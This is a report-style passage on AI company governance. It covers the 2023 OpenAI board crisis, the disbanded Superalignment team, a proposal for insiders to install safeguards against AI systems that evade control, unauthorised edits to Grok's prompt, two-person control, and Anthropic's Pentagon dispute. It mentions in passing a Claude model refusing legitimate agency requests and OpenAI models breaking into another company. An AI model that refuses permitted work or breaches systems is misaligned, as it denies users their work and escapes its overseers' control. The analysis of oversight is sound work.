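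On one reading, the employees defeated the only body with the power and the duty to restrain OpenAI. Its founders had given the board control so that commercial pressure would not decide how the company developed AI. When the directors used that control to fire Altman, the chief executive, staff and investors forced them to reverse the decision, and most of the directors had to leave. Fortune (2023) concluded the next day that it "looks like the money won" and predicted that OpenAI would move further from its "safety-first roots". Several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left in 2024. According to California Insider, Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

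On the other reading, the employees corrected a bad decision, or at least one that the directors had failed to justify. The board had removed the head of an $86 billion company on evidence it had barely checked and would not disclose. Murati, who had supplied much of that evidence, wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Nadella asked them for details and got no useful answer. In March 2024 the law firm that investigated the affair concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. But OpenAI never published a written report of the investigation, and the directors who received its findings owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back.

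The evidence supports parts of both readings. The directors had serious reasons to distrust Altman but explained them very badly. The employees were entitled to an explanation, but they did not wait for one before demanding that he return. Most had not seen the memo, so they could not judge whether the board was right. Murati and Sutskever knew what was in it and signed anyway. In their testimony, both said they had feared the company would collapse, and neither withdrew the criticisms of Altman. Once nearly everyone had threatened to leave, OpenAI's immediate survival mattered more than Altman's fitness to run it.

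A company can't easily solve this problem by changing its constitution. Anthropic's investors and clients asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic had set up a trust that would eventually elect most of its directors, but TIME reported that those directors would still owe duties to shareholders and so probably couldn't do anything as drastic. That may protect a chief executive, but the board would still have no protection from staff who would rather leave than accept its decision. Toner and McCauley have since argued that self-regulation by AI companies is unenforceable without outside oversight, and that governments must take an active role.

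The employees won because OpenAI could not replace them. In principle they could have used the same leverage for any purpose they agreed on, including blocking the release of a dangerous model, but they would have had much less help. In 2023 they had the support of their ousted chief executive and of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, and the outcome they wanted protected their shares. Employees who refused to release a profitable model would be acting against all of these interests, and Microsoft would have little reason to offer them jobs. The 747 signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many people at OpenAI would refuse an order they thought unsafe.

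## Safety researchers without compute at OpenAI, and the "ten people on the inside" proposal

OpenAI's staff could overrule the board in November 2023 because the company could not run without them. At the same time, OpenAI's Superalignment team was struggling to get chips for its research on the worst dangers of AI. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman that November, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to the problem. Ten months later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team.

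### The promise of 20%

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever warned that superintelligent systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years, and the team hoped to solve the core technical problems in that time.

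Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the Superalignment team got far less, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

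Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could count compute that other teams used for alignment, and it later said it was still upholding the commitment. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If the team had received 5% of the July 2023 total each year, its share of the company's compute would have fallen to 2.5% once that compute had doubled. On the most generous reading, OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver. But within a year it disbanded the team it had called its "chief basic research bet", so it is hard to believe that it planned to provide the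 compute later.

Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the November crisis. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman came back, and he had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team was already short of compute under Sutskever and the shortage worsened without him.

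All of these sources were anonymous, and people who have lost budget fights may remember them as more one-sided than they were. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his departure. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

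Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe. They may have thought Superalignment's research was a poor use of scarce chips. The team disagreed but had no way to change how the chips were allocated.

### Why the team could not bargain

The Superalignment researchers knew as much as anyone about the danger, but ChatGPT did not depend on their work. They made up about 3% of OpenAI's staff, and the company did not need their approval to release a model. Refusing to work would have stopped only the research they wanted to do. Management could deny them chips without putting any product at risk.

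OpenAI's safety researchers could leave, and the departures did embarrass the company. But a researcher who leaves a lab for lack of compute may well end up with even less. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research, it said that some alignment work depends on frontier models and "significant compute" and is often hard for outsiders to do. Another large lab can offer both, and John Schulman, who had been leading OpenAI's alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024.

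Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in the months around Leike's resignation, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covers later departures. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person), resigned in October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for it, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI broke up his team too. Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left in November.

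OpenAI also reassigned people who had not asked to move. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". None of these changes appears to have delayed a product.

### Ten worried people in a careless company

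A safety researcher in this position might stay and settle for much less. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worked out what that could involve. Redwood studies how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to evade their developers' safeguards.

In his post, Shlegeris sorts AI developers by how careful they are. The most careful would want less than a 1% chance that their AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the systems tried quite hard to escape. He doubts that competition will allow such caution. Other developers would be reasonable but in a great hurry, and some would be fighting a war for survival and willing to run almost any risk. He concentrates on a developer that is both rushed and unreasonable. Its leaders occasionally talk about the dangers of AI, but unlike ten of their employees,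 they don't take seriously the risk of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers never intended.

The ten could gather evidence of danger to win over colleagues, put safeguards in place, or do alignment research. Shlegeris says most about safeguards. He assumes the company is a "do-ocracy", where people who take on a job are largely free to do it their own way. But the ten have little political capital, and must make it easier for the company to let them continue than to fire them. Their measures must therefore use few resources and be very easy for everyone else to follow, because colleagues whose work became harder would get them reversed. A safeguard can be complicated if only the team has to deal with the complications.

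He also wants people outside the company to help, since most people worried about AI will work elsewhere. If the careless company is well ahead of its rivals, more responsible labs should perhaps prioritize safety research that the careless company could adopt over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research for the common good to labs where it is easier to do.

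### How much compute the ten would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's compute. One commenter, probably Ryan Greenblatt, who had developed many of the ideas with him, explained that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would get 1% if compute were divided by headcount. They could get somewhat more, the commenter added, because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use AI internally, would seem sensible to managers who didn't share their fears.

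Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started at 1% but thought the true figure would be lower. He argued that safety teams usually need less compute than the teams that make models more capable, and that the company would value their work less, since otherwise its other researchers would already be doing it. He guessed 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually good group. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI's promise to Superalignment had amounted to, and asked why a careless company in a hurry would give so much to a subject it didn't care about.

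Superalignment's history supports the lower figures. The team had more than twice as many people as Shlegeris's group, a co-founder in charge and a public promise from the company, and managers still refused its requests. But Shah did not think the amount of compute mattered very much, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. Safeguards that need little compute would also be less vulnerable to a vice president's refusal than Superalignment's plan, which needed enormous computing power to succeed.

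### Whether ten people could change anything

Shah's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody else's work harder. He wrote that outsiders underestimate how complicated a large company's systems are, and that even getting information means bothering people. A second commenter agreed, saying that engineers tend to get a system barely working and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

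Shah's one exception was checking the company's internal use of AI after the event instead of interrupting it. This would still inconvenience some people, but probably not many, and the ten could combine it with analysis the company wanted anyway. Someone replied that he was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Someone else suggested safeguards that improve the product, for instance by catching users who trick a model into ignoring its rules.

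Shah's objection is probably right if taken literally, but Shlegeris only needs measures that cause colleagues very little trouble. How much trouble they would put up with depends on the company and on who is asking. A commenter, Zac, thought Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence of safety staff in a careless company. Shah agreed that ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but thought ten random safety researchers probably would not. The reply to Shah conceded that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. A careless company is unlikely to look for such people.

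Another commenter listed ways even measures that need few resources could fail. One was that information might stay in silos, so the ten could not see what other teams were doing and would need someone on each team to check its work for them. Shah replied that poor information flow is normal in any fast-moving company of more than 1,000 people unless the company works to prevent it. He expected most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to agree. A former OpenAI employee gave a similar account to Obsolete, saying that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

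The company might also decide that people worried about misalignment cause constant problems, and stop hiring them. The ten would then dwindle as members left. Or AI systems might do so much of the work that the leaders could run their most important project in secret with a small trusted group, either to prevent leaks or to seize power. Safety staff outside the group would not know about the project, so their safeguards would probably not cover it.

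### Quiet influence and open refusal

The ten keep their jobs because they are little burden to the company, while employees who refuse work have leverage because losing them would badly hurt it. One person would find it hard to use both methods. A researcher whose colleagues tolerate her because she never gets in their way will probably lose that tolerance if she openly opposes a release, and the release can go ahead anyway if she isn't one of the operators.

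Quiet influence has the large advantage of needing few people. Blocking a job by refusal can require most of the engineers able to do it, but two or three people can install a safeguard in a company of thousands, provided nobody objects enough to remove it. This works best against dangers that the leaders would also like to avoid if they had to give up nothing to do so, such as an AI system that escapes. It is much weaker against leaders who mean to misuse a model, because they have a reason to order the safeguard's removal. The ten could refuse that order, but another engineer could probably carry it out.

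The online essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* takes a harsher view of safety staff. It argues that managers can order employees to do research they never signed up for and fire those who refuse. Meanwhile, the staff's presence makes the lab look responsible, which helps it recruit researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. This second point is a serious drawback of staying quietly, since the public sees a safety team and can't tell that managers are ignoring it. However, if a lab values looking responsible, its safety staff have a little leverage, because they can damage that image, though only once, by leaving and explaining why.

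Commenters on Shlegeris's post disagreed over whether people who had left should have stayed. In one reply, apparently from Shlegeris, he said he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills, but did not give this advice about Anthropic, which had many. Most of those who left had found their workplaces very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Zac thought that the few who quit in protest had not seen staying as a viable option. A former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of its leaders was a significant factor in his leaving, but that its safety policies were not. He added that many of the policies he and other safety staff had pushed for were valuable mostly as signals. If he is right, winning some of the disputes that safety staff lost would have made little practical difference.

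### Safety staff in 2025 and 2026

Shlegeris hoped that every major developer would have at least some staff working on misalignment. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly counted about 373 people in safety roles at four labs as of March 2026, or 3.4% of their staff. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI reportedly had two or three, so adding Shlegeris's ten people would have been a large increase at xAI but a barely noticeable one at OpenAI.

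Even with 200 people, OpenAI's safety staff could not count on keeping their leaders or their teams. In April 2025 Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Mądry's successor at Preparedness, had stepped down to become an intern on a healthcare team. By then, OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president.

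The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness altogether at the end of July, shortly after several of OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to an update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

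Spreading safety staff around a company could help them, because they would work beside the engineers whose systems they want to change and would hear about new projects sooner. But they would also answer to managers with products to ship, and might find it harder to object as a group.

There is less evidence about what they changed. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson suggested that this description was unfair. The spokesperson also said that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired an internal safety committee, was deciding which safeguards models needed. That is formal authority, which neither Superalignment nor Shlegeris's ten had, but executives gave it to her and could presumably take it back. The public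 record probably also understates the influence of safety staff, because news outlets report resignations but not safeguards that colleagues barely notice.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. If the assessors can speak freely to staff and publish what they learn, a safety researcher could make a problem known without first having to resign as Leike did, but OpenAI's managers would still decide how much compute she gets.

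## One employee's changes to Grok at xAI, and two-person control

In February 2025, and again in May, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, blamed an employee for an unauthorised change to its chatbot, Grok. One employee could apparently change what Grok told the public without asking anyone.

Neither change required rare skill. Like most chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, which is written instructions that the company places ahead of each user's question. Anyone with permission to edit that text can change Grok's answers without retraining the model and with almost no compute.

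### The changes of February and May 2025

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, X users noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read the prompt, so they could see why Grok was leaving those sources out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said Musk was not involved and blamed an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI for making the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

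eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI had a review step and it failed. The employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help". If that is right, nobody had to order the change. The employee guessed what would protect the company or please its owner, and had enough access to act on the guess.

The second change came in the early hours of 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For several hours that day, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. xAI restored the earlier prompt and said late the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI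 Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI is the main source for both stories, and it had an interest in blaming someone other than its leaders. Newsday (2025) attributed the May change to an employee, but xAI did not disclose who it was or how they had done it, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok gave users its own account of its instructions, which is weak evidence because chatbots often make such things up. People had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were altering its answers for political reasons, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI's internal records might show who made the edits and on whose instructions, but the company's public statements do not.

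If xAI's account is true, it shows a danger in operational knowledge that the earlier cases did not. An engineer who can edit the prompt by herself could remove a dishonest instruction that her boss had inserted. A malicious engineer with the same access could insert one just as easily, and colleagues may find out only afterwards.

### What became of xAI's promises

In May xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

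The company kept the first promise at least in part, since xAI still had a public collection of Grok prompts on GitHub in October 2025. But the collection was not always complete. In July of that year Grok posted antisemitic remarks, which were later attributed to a system prompt containing the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison could not find that text in the history of the published prompts. He called xAI's manual process for publishing prompts "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested that the company publish each new one automatically.

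Outsiders have a harder time telling whether xAI tightened its reviews. That July, two months after the company's promise, a congressional task force wrote to ask what checks it had enacted (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025), so legislators evidently could not tell what xAI had done. The letter also mentions that xAI had blamed the May modification for a comment in which Grok denied the Holocaust.

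The July prompt is some evidence that the new checks were inadequate, however the line about political correctness got into it. Reviewers may have approved the line, in which case the review worked as designed and still let through a harmful instruction. Or the line may have reached Grok without review, or have been there since before the new checks.

Outsiders noticed both earlier changes, the February one by reading the prompt and the May one from Grok's strange replies. Babuschkin took the first episode as proof that "the system is working as it should". That was a fair defence of open prompts, but users would not see a change to a model that xAI ran privately for itself or for a government.

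### How security teams plan for insiders

Security specialists assume that some employees will make mistakes and that a few may be hostile. For its 2024 report on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The report sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Some of the rules on access and approval |
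|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the company logs who opens the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | The whole development team may have access |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and the company's own employees | At least two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Colleagues have at least 24 hours to see and block a change to the code that controls access to the weights |
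| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone |

The second level does not cover insider threats, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only that level. At the third level, up to 100 people could run their own code under a data cap, up to 50 could handle the weights freely in isolation, and up to 20 could make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

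RAND also considers that the dangerous insider may be senior. Its list of ways to steal weights includes deals with some or all of a company's leaders to hand over access. At the fourth level, the security team has a veto "formally and in practice" over decisions that might weaken security, even commercially important ones. If suspected illegitimate access involves a senior official, staff have instructions for reporting it to people outside the company, such as the FBI.

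But RAND wrote these rules to prevent theft, and its report largely leaves out tampering with a model and misuse through legitimate channels. A company could meet every requirement of the fifth level and still put a dishonest instruction in its own chatbot's prompt.

Developers don't publish which level they have reached. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most frontier labs were just completing the second level and becoming established at the third. She thought a few of the most advanced might have some fourth-level measures, and that others were much further behind. Thiergart is well informed, as she co-leads a group of about 40 people who want American labs to have the option of reaching the fifth level within three years. But she was giving her own impression, and labs may have improved since. She also warned that the extreme compartmentalisation common in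 government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

Anthropic's published policy in 2025 promised protection against "basic" insiders, who had no access to the systems that process model weights. The promise did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it. It therefore left out many of the operators, who are the people best able to misuse a model or to stop someone else from misusing it.

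Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) didn't make clear whether cloud companies' staff counted as insiders. Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that executives at Google, Amazon or Microsoft could order their staff to extract Claude's weights from machines in their own data centres. Anthropic employees replied that the policy's exclusion of insiders covered this threat, and one doubted any such company would try it. Habryka thought their reading expanded the group of insiders from perhaps 50 to 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000. The employee who had expressed doubt did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access. Anthropic has since replaced the policy.

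### The arithmetic of two-person control

Two-person control, which Anthropic uses for its weights, can cover any sensitive action, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. Suppose that *m* approvers must all agree to an order, and that each would refuse a bad one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The order goes through only if every approver accepts it, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance that they block it is therefore

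$$P(\text{block})=1-(1-p)^m$$

If two approvers would each refuse half the time, the chance that at least one blocks a change is 75%. If each would refuse only one time in ten, it is 19%. A third approver raises these figures to 88% and 27%. A company would need 14 approvers who each refuse one time in ten to get past 75%, so the approvers' willingness to refuse matters much more than their number.

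Even so, refusal is far more powerful under the rule than when staff merely withhold their labour. One refusal is enough, whereas eight of the ten engineers had to refuse in the earlier example, where the job needed three.

Here *p* is the chance that an approver both recognises a bad order and refuses it. If she recognises half of the bad orders and refuses half of those, *p* is 25%, and two such approvers block 44% of them. Grok's reviewers in February failed to recognise that the change was bad, so their willingness to refuse made no difference. The formula also holds only if nobody can skip the approval. xAI admitted that someone did so in May, so the reviewers had no chance of blocking that change.

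The two-person rule is weaker against a rogue employee if the company counts her as one of the two, because she then needs only one colleague's consent and the chance of a block is *p*. Approvers may also follow each other's decisions. Two people who always decide alike give no more protection than one, and a reviewer who sees a trusted colleague's name on a change may hardly read it.

Requiring more approvers also holds up more good changes. If each approver wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, two will hold up about 10% of them and five will hold up 23%. A company can tolerate those delays for copying the weights, which it seldom needs to do, but probably not for every line of code.

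### When the leader chooses the approvers

Security teams mostly use two-person control to stop one employee from acting alone. It is much less effective against a chief executive, who usually chooses the approvers. Replacing two approvers who would each refuse half the time with two who would each refuse one time in ten cuts the chance of a block from 75% to 19%. The chief executive can find such approvers by promoting people who have never objected to anything, without asking anyone to promise obedience.

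The chief executive may not need to change who the approvers are. Suppose ten people can approve an order, any two of them are enough, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing a bad one. If he can ask all ten, he has only about a 1% chance of failing, because at least nine would have to refuse. An ordinary employee trying the same thing would find it much harder to ask all ten, because any of them might report her.

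A company needs some way to override two-person control so that it can make an urgent security fix when an approver is asleep or ill. But if the chief executive can use the same override whenever he likes, the approvers only advise him. The override would be safer if every use automatically alerted the board, which wouldn't stop him but would keep him from acting secretly. If he also controls the board, the alert could go to someone outside the company instead.

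For two-person control to bind a leader, someone else must appoint the approvers, and removing one should take longer than the leader can wait for an order to be carried out. The approvers would also need to know what they are approving. An engineer who sees only a request to copy a file can't judge whether its destination is lawful. Companies may have AI systems handle some of these approvals, but that helps only if the leader does not control how the systems decide.

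### Stop-work authority

Some hazardous industries go further and let any worker halt a task that looks unsafe. The United States requires offshore oil and gas companies to give everyone on a platform this stop-work authority and to protect those who use it from reprisal. A worker can use it without any colleague's agreement. Work resumes once an authorized person decides that the danger has passed.

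When any one person can stop a job, having more people makes a block more likely, whereas with ordinary refusals, as in the earlier staffing model, a larger pool of engineers made a block less likely. If 50 people know about a dangerous job and each has a 10% chance of stopping it, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time. But false alarms also become more likely. If each of the 50 has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a sound job, work will stop needlessly about 40% of the time.

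An oil company can accept that because a short stop costs far less than an explosion. Workers can often see the danger, such as a leaking valve, and the company doesn't want an explosion either. In an AI company the danger may be a disputed test result, and employees may disagree for months about what it means. If the leaders themselves intend the misuse, letting them decide when work resumes defeats the purpose.

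Stop-work authority would suit some tasks better than others. A lab could probably let any engineer pause the release of a new model for a day or two without much harm, while people outside the product team looked at her reasons. For a service already in use, the company would have to work out in advance which parts it could shut down and what would replace them. Stop-work authority would do little about misuse by a small, secret group.

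### Whether tighter security helps those who refuse

Tighter security takes some power away from staff. An employee can no longer quietly undo an instruction she thinks is dishonest, and fewer of her colleagues know enough to object. Managers also learn more about her. RAND recommends screening people with access to the weights every six months, and telling employees that the company monitors how they use the weights. It cites a finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. A manager looking for such signs might easily list an engineer who argues against a military contract alongside potential thieves.

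Stricter rules would take away employees' power to act secretly and alone, which is mostly a good thing given what one person could apparently do to Grok. The rules may even help staff who refuse openly. When a change needs an engineer's approval, withholding it is part of her job, so her employer will find it harder to treat her as insubordinate. If only 20 people can copy the weights, each refusal counts for more, at least until the company authorises someone else. RAND proposed a 24-hour wait so that an intruder could not push a change through overnight, but the wait would also give an objector a day to reach a director or a lawyer.

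If left to themselves, managers will probably adopt only the parts of two-person control that restrain their staff. They decide who has access, and they read the logs. But the same software can enforce a rule against an engineer or a chief executive, so the added difficulty of including the chief executive is mainly political. If xAI had enforced such a rule on everyone in May 2025, whoever wanted Grok to talk about South Africa would have had to ask a second person, who would have known who was asking.

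## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and whether a model can be used without its makers

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the United States military use Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then tried to shut Anthropic out of federal and defence work. At Google and OpenAI, employees had opposed their own managers or directors, but Anthropic's managers refused a government that had threatened to compel them. The dispute also produced sworn evidence about how much a government needs a model's makers once it has the model.

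### The two limits and the deadline of 27 February

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

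In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted one.

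Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as too risky for the military to use and the other as too important for it to lose.

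Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

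The formal designations, under two different laws, were dated 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. If he was right, a few engineers could have interrupted a military operation on their leaders' orders, or perhaps on their own initiative.

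Anthropic answered with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector work. He said that once a model is running on a national security system, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what the Pentagon asks it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

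Ramasamy's employer had an obvious interest in this answer, but the government offered no evidence against the answer and relied on his account of the testing in its own argument. In a second declaration on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

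This is strong evidence that engineers lose most of their control when a model moves to a system that someone else runs. That conclusion doesn't apply to Anthropic's commercial service, where the company's safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene, and where employees could presumably cut off a customer. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or detecting violations. Google's staff raised the same problem in their April letter about Gemini.

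The makers keep some influence through training, because a model may decline a task even when nobody at the company is watching. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Safeguards built in during training can therefore restrict a government customer, but they can also block legitimate work. Once the model is on a classified network, its makers can't loosen or tighten those safeguards from outside.

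### How much help each demand would need

If the Pentagon wanted only to use its existing copy of Claude without the contract limits, it would need an executive's signature but no work from Anthropic's engineers. Even without the signature, the engineers could not stop the Pentagon from ignoring the terms, so they would have almost nothing to withhold. Engineers at the cloud providers and defence contractors that run the model would have more to withhold, and their employers' interests lie with the Pentagon at least as much as with Anthropic.

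Keeping the model in service takes somewhat more help. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests while a model is being tested, and some faults may be hard to diagnose without the people who trained it. The government evidently wanted this help to continue for a while, since Hegseth said Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months and Trump threatened the company with consequences if it didn't cooperate. But a static model that already works might run for a long time without its makers, although nobody has published a test of how long.

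To produce a better model, however, Anthropic would need its cluster engineers, researchers and much of the rest of its technical staff. Events in April suggest how much this matters. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials, gave government partners access, and held talks with the White House that it described as "productive and constructive". According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. Officials who had said they didn't need Anthropic's technology wanted the next version, which only Anthropic's staff could have made.

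Retraining Claude without its safeguards would take skilled people, but perhaps not many, since post-training is cheap. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or its contractors could alter the copies they ran. If they could, they might use their own researchers or hire some from a rival developer. These researchers would know less than Anthropic's staff about how Claude was trained and might make it worse at other tasks, so the job would probably take them longer.

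If the government didn't have usable weights, it would need people inside Anthropic either to hand them over or to retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A united staff could refuse, but if the job took only a few researchers, an employer under a legal order could look for willing ones. So staff probably have more leverage over the next model than over the removal of safeguards from the current one, even though many of them might object more strongly to the removal.

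### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Act gives the president two main powers over companies. He can require them to put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, which governments do regularly. He can also make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Governments used allocation to ration metals during the Korean War and redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes the broader powers to compel contracts and allocate resources as largely untested.

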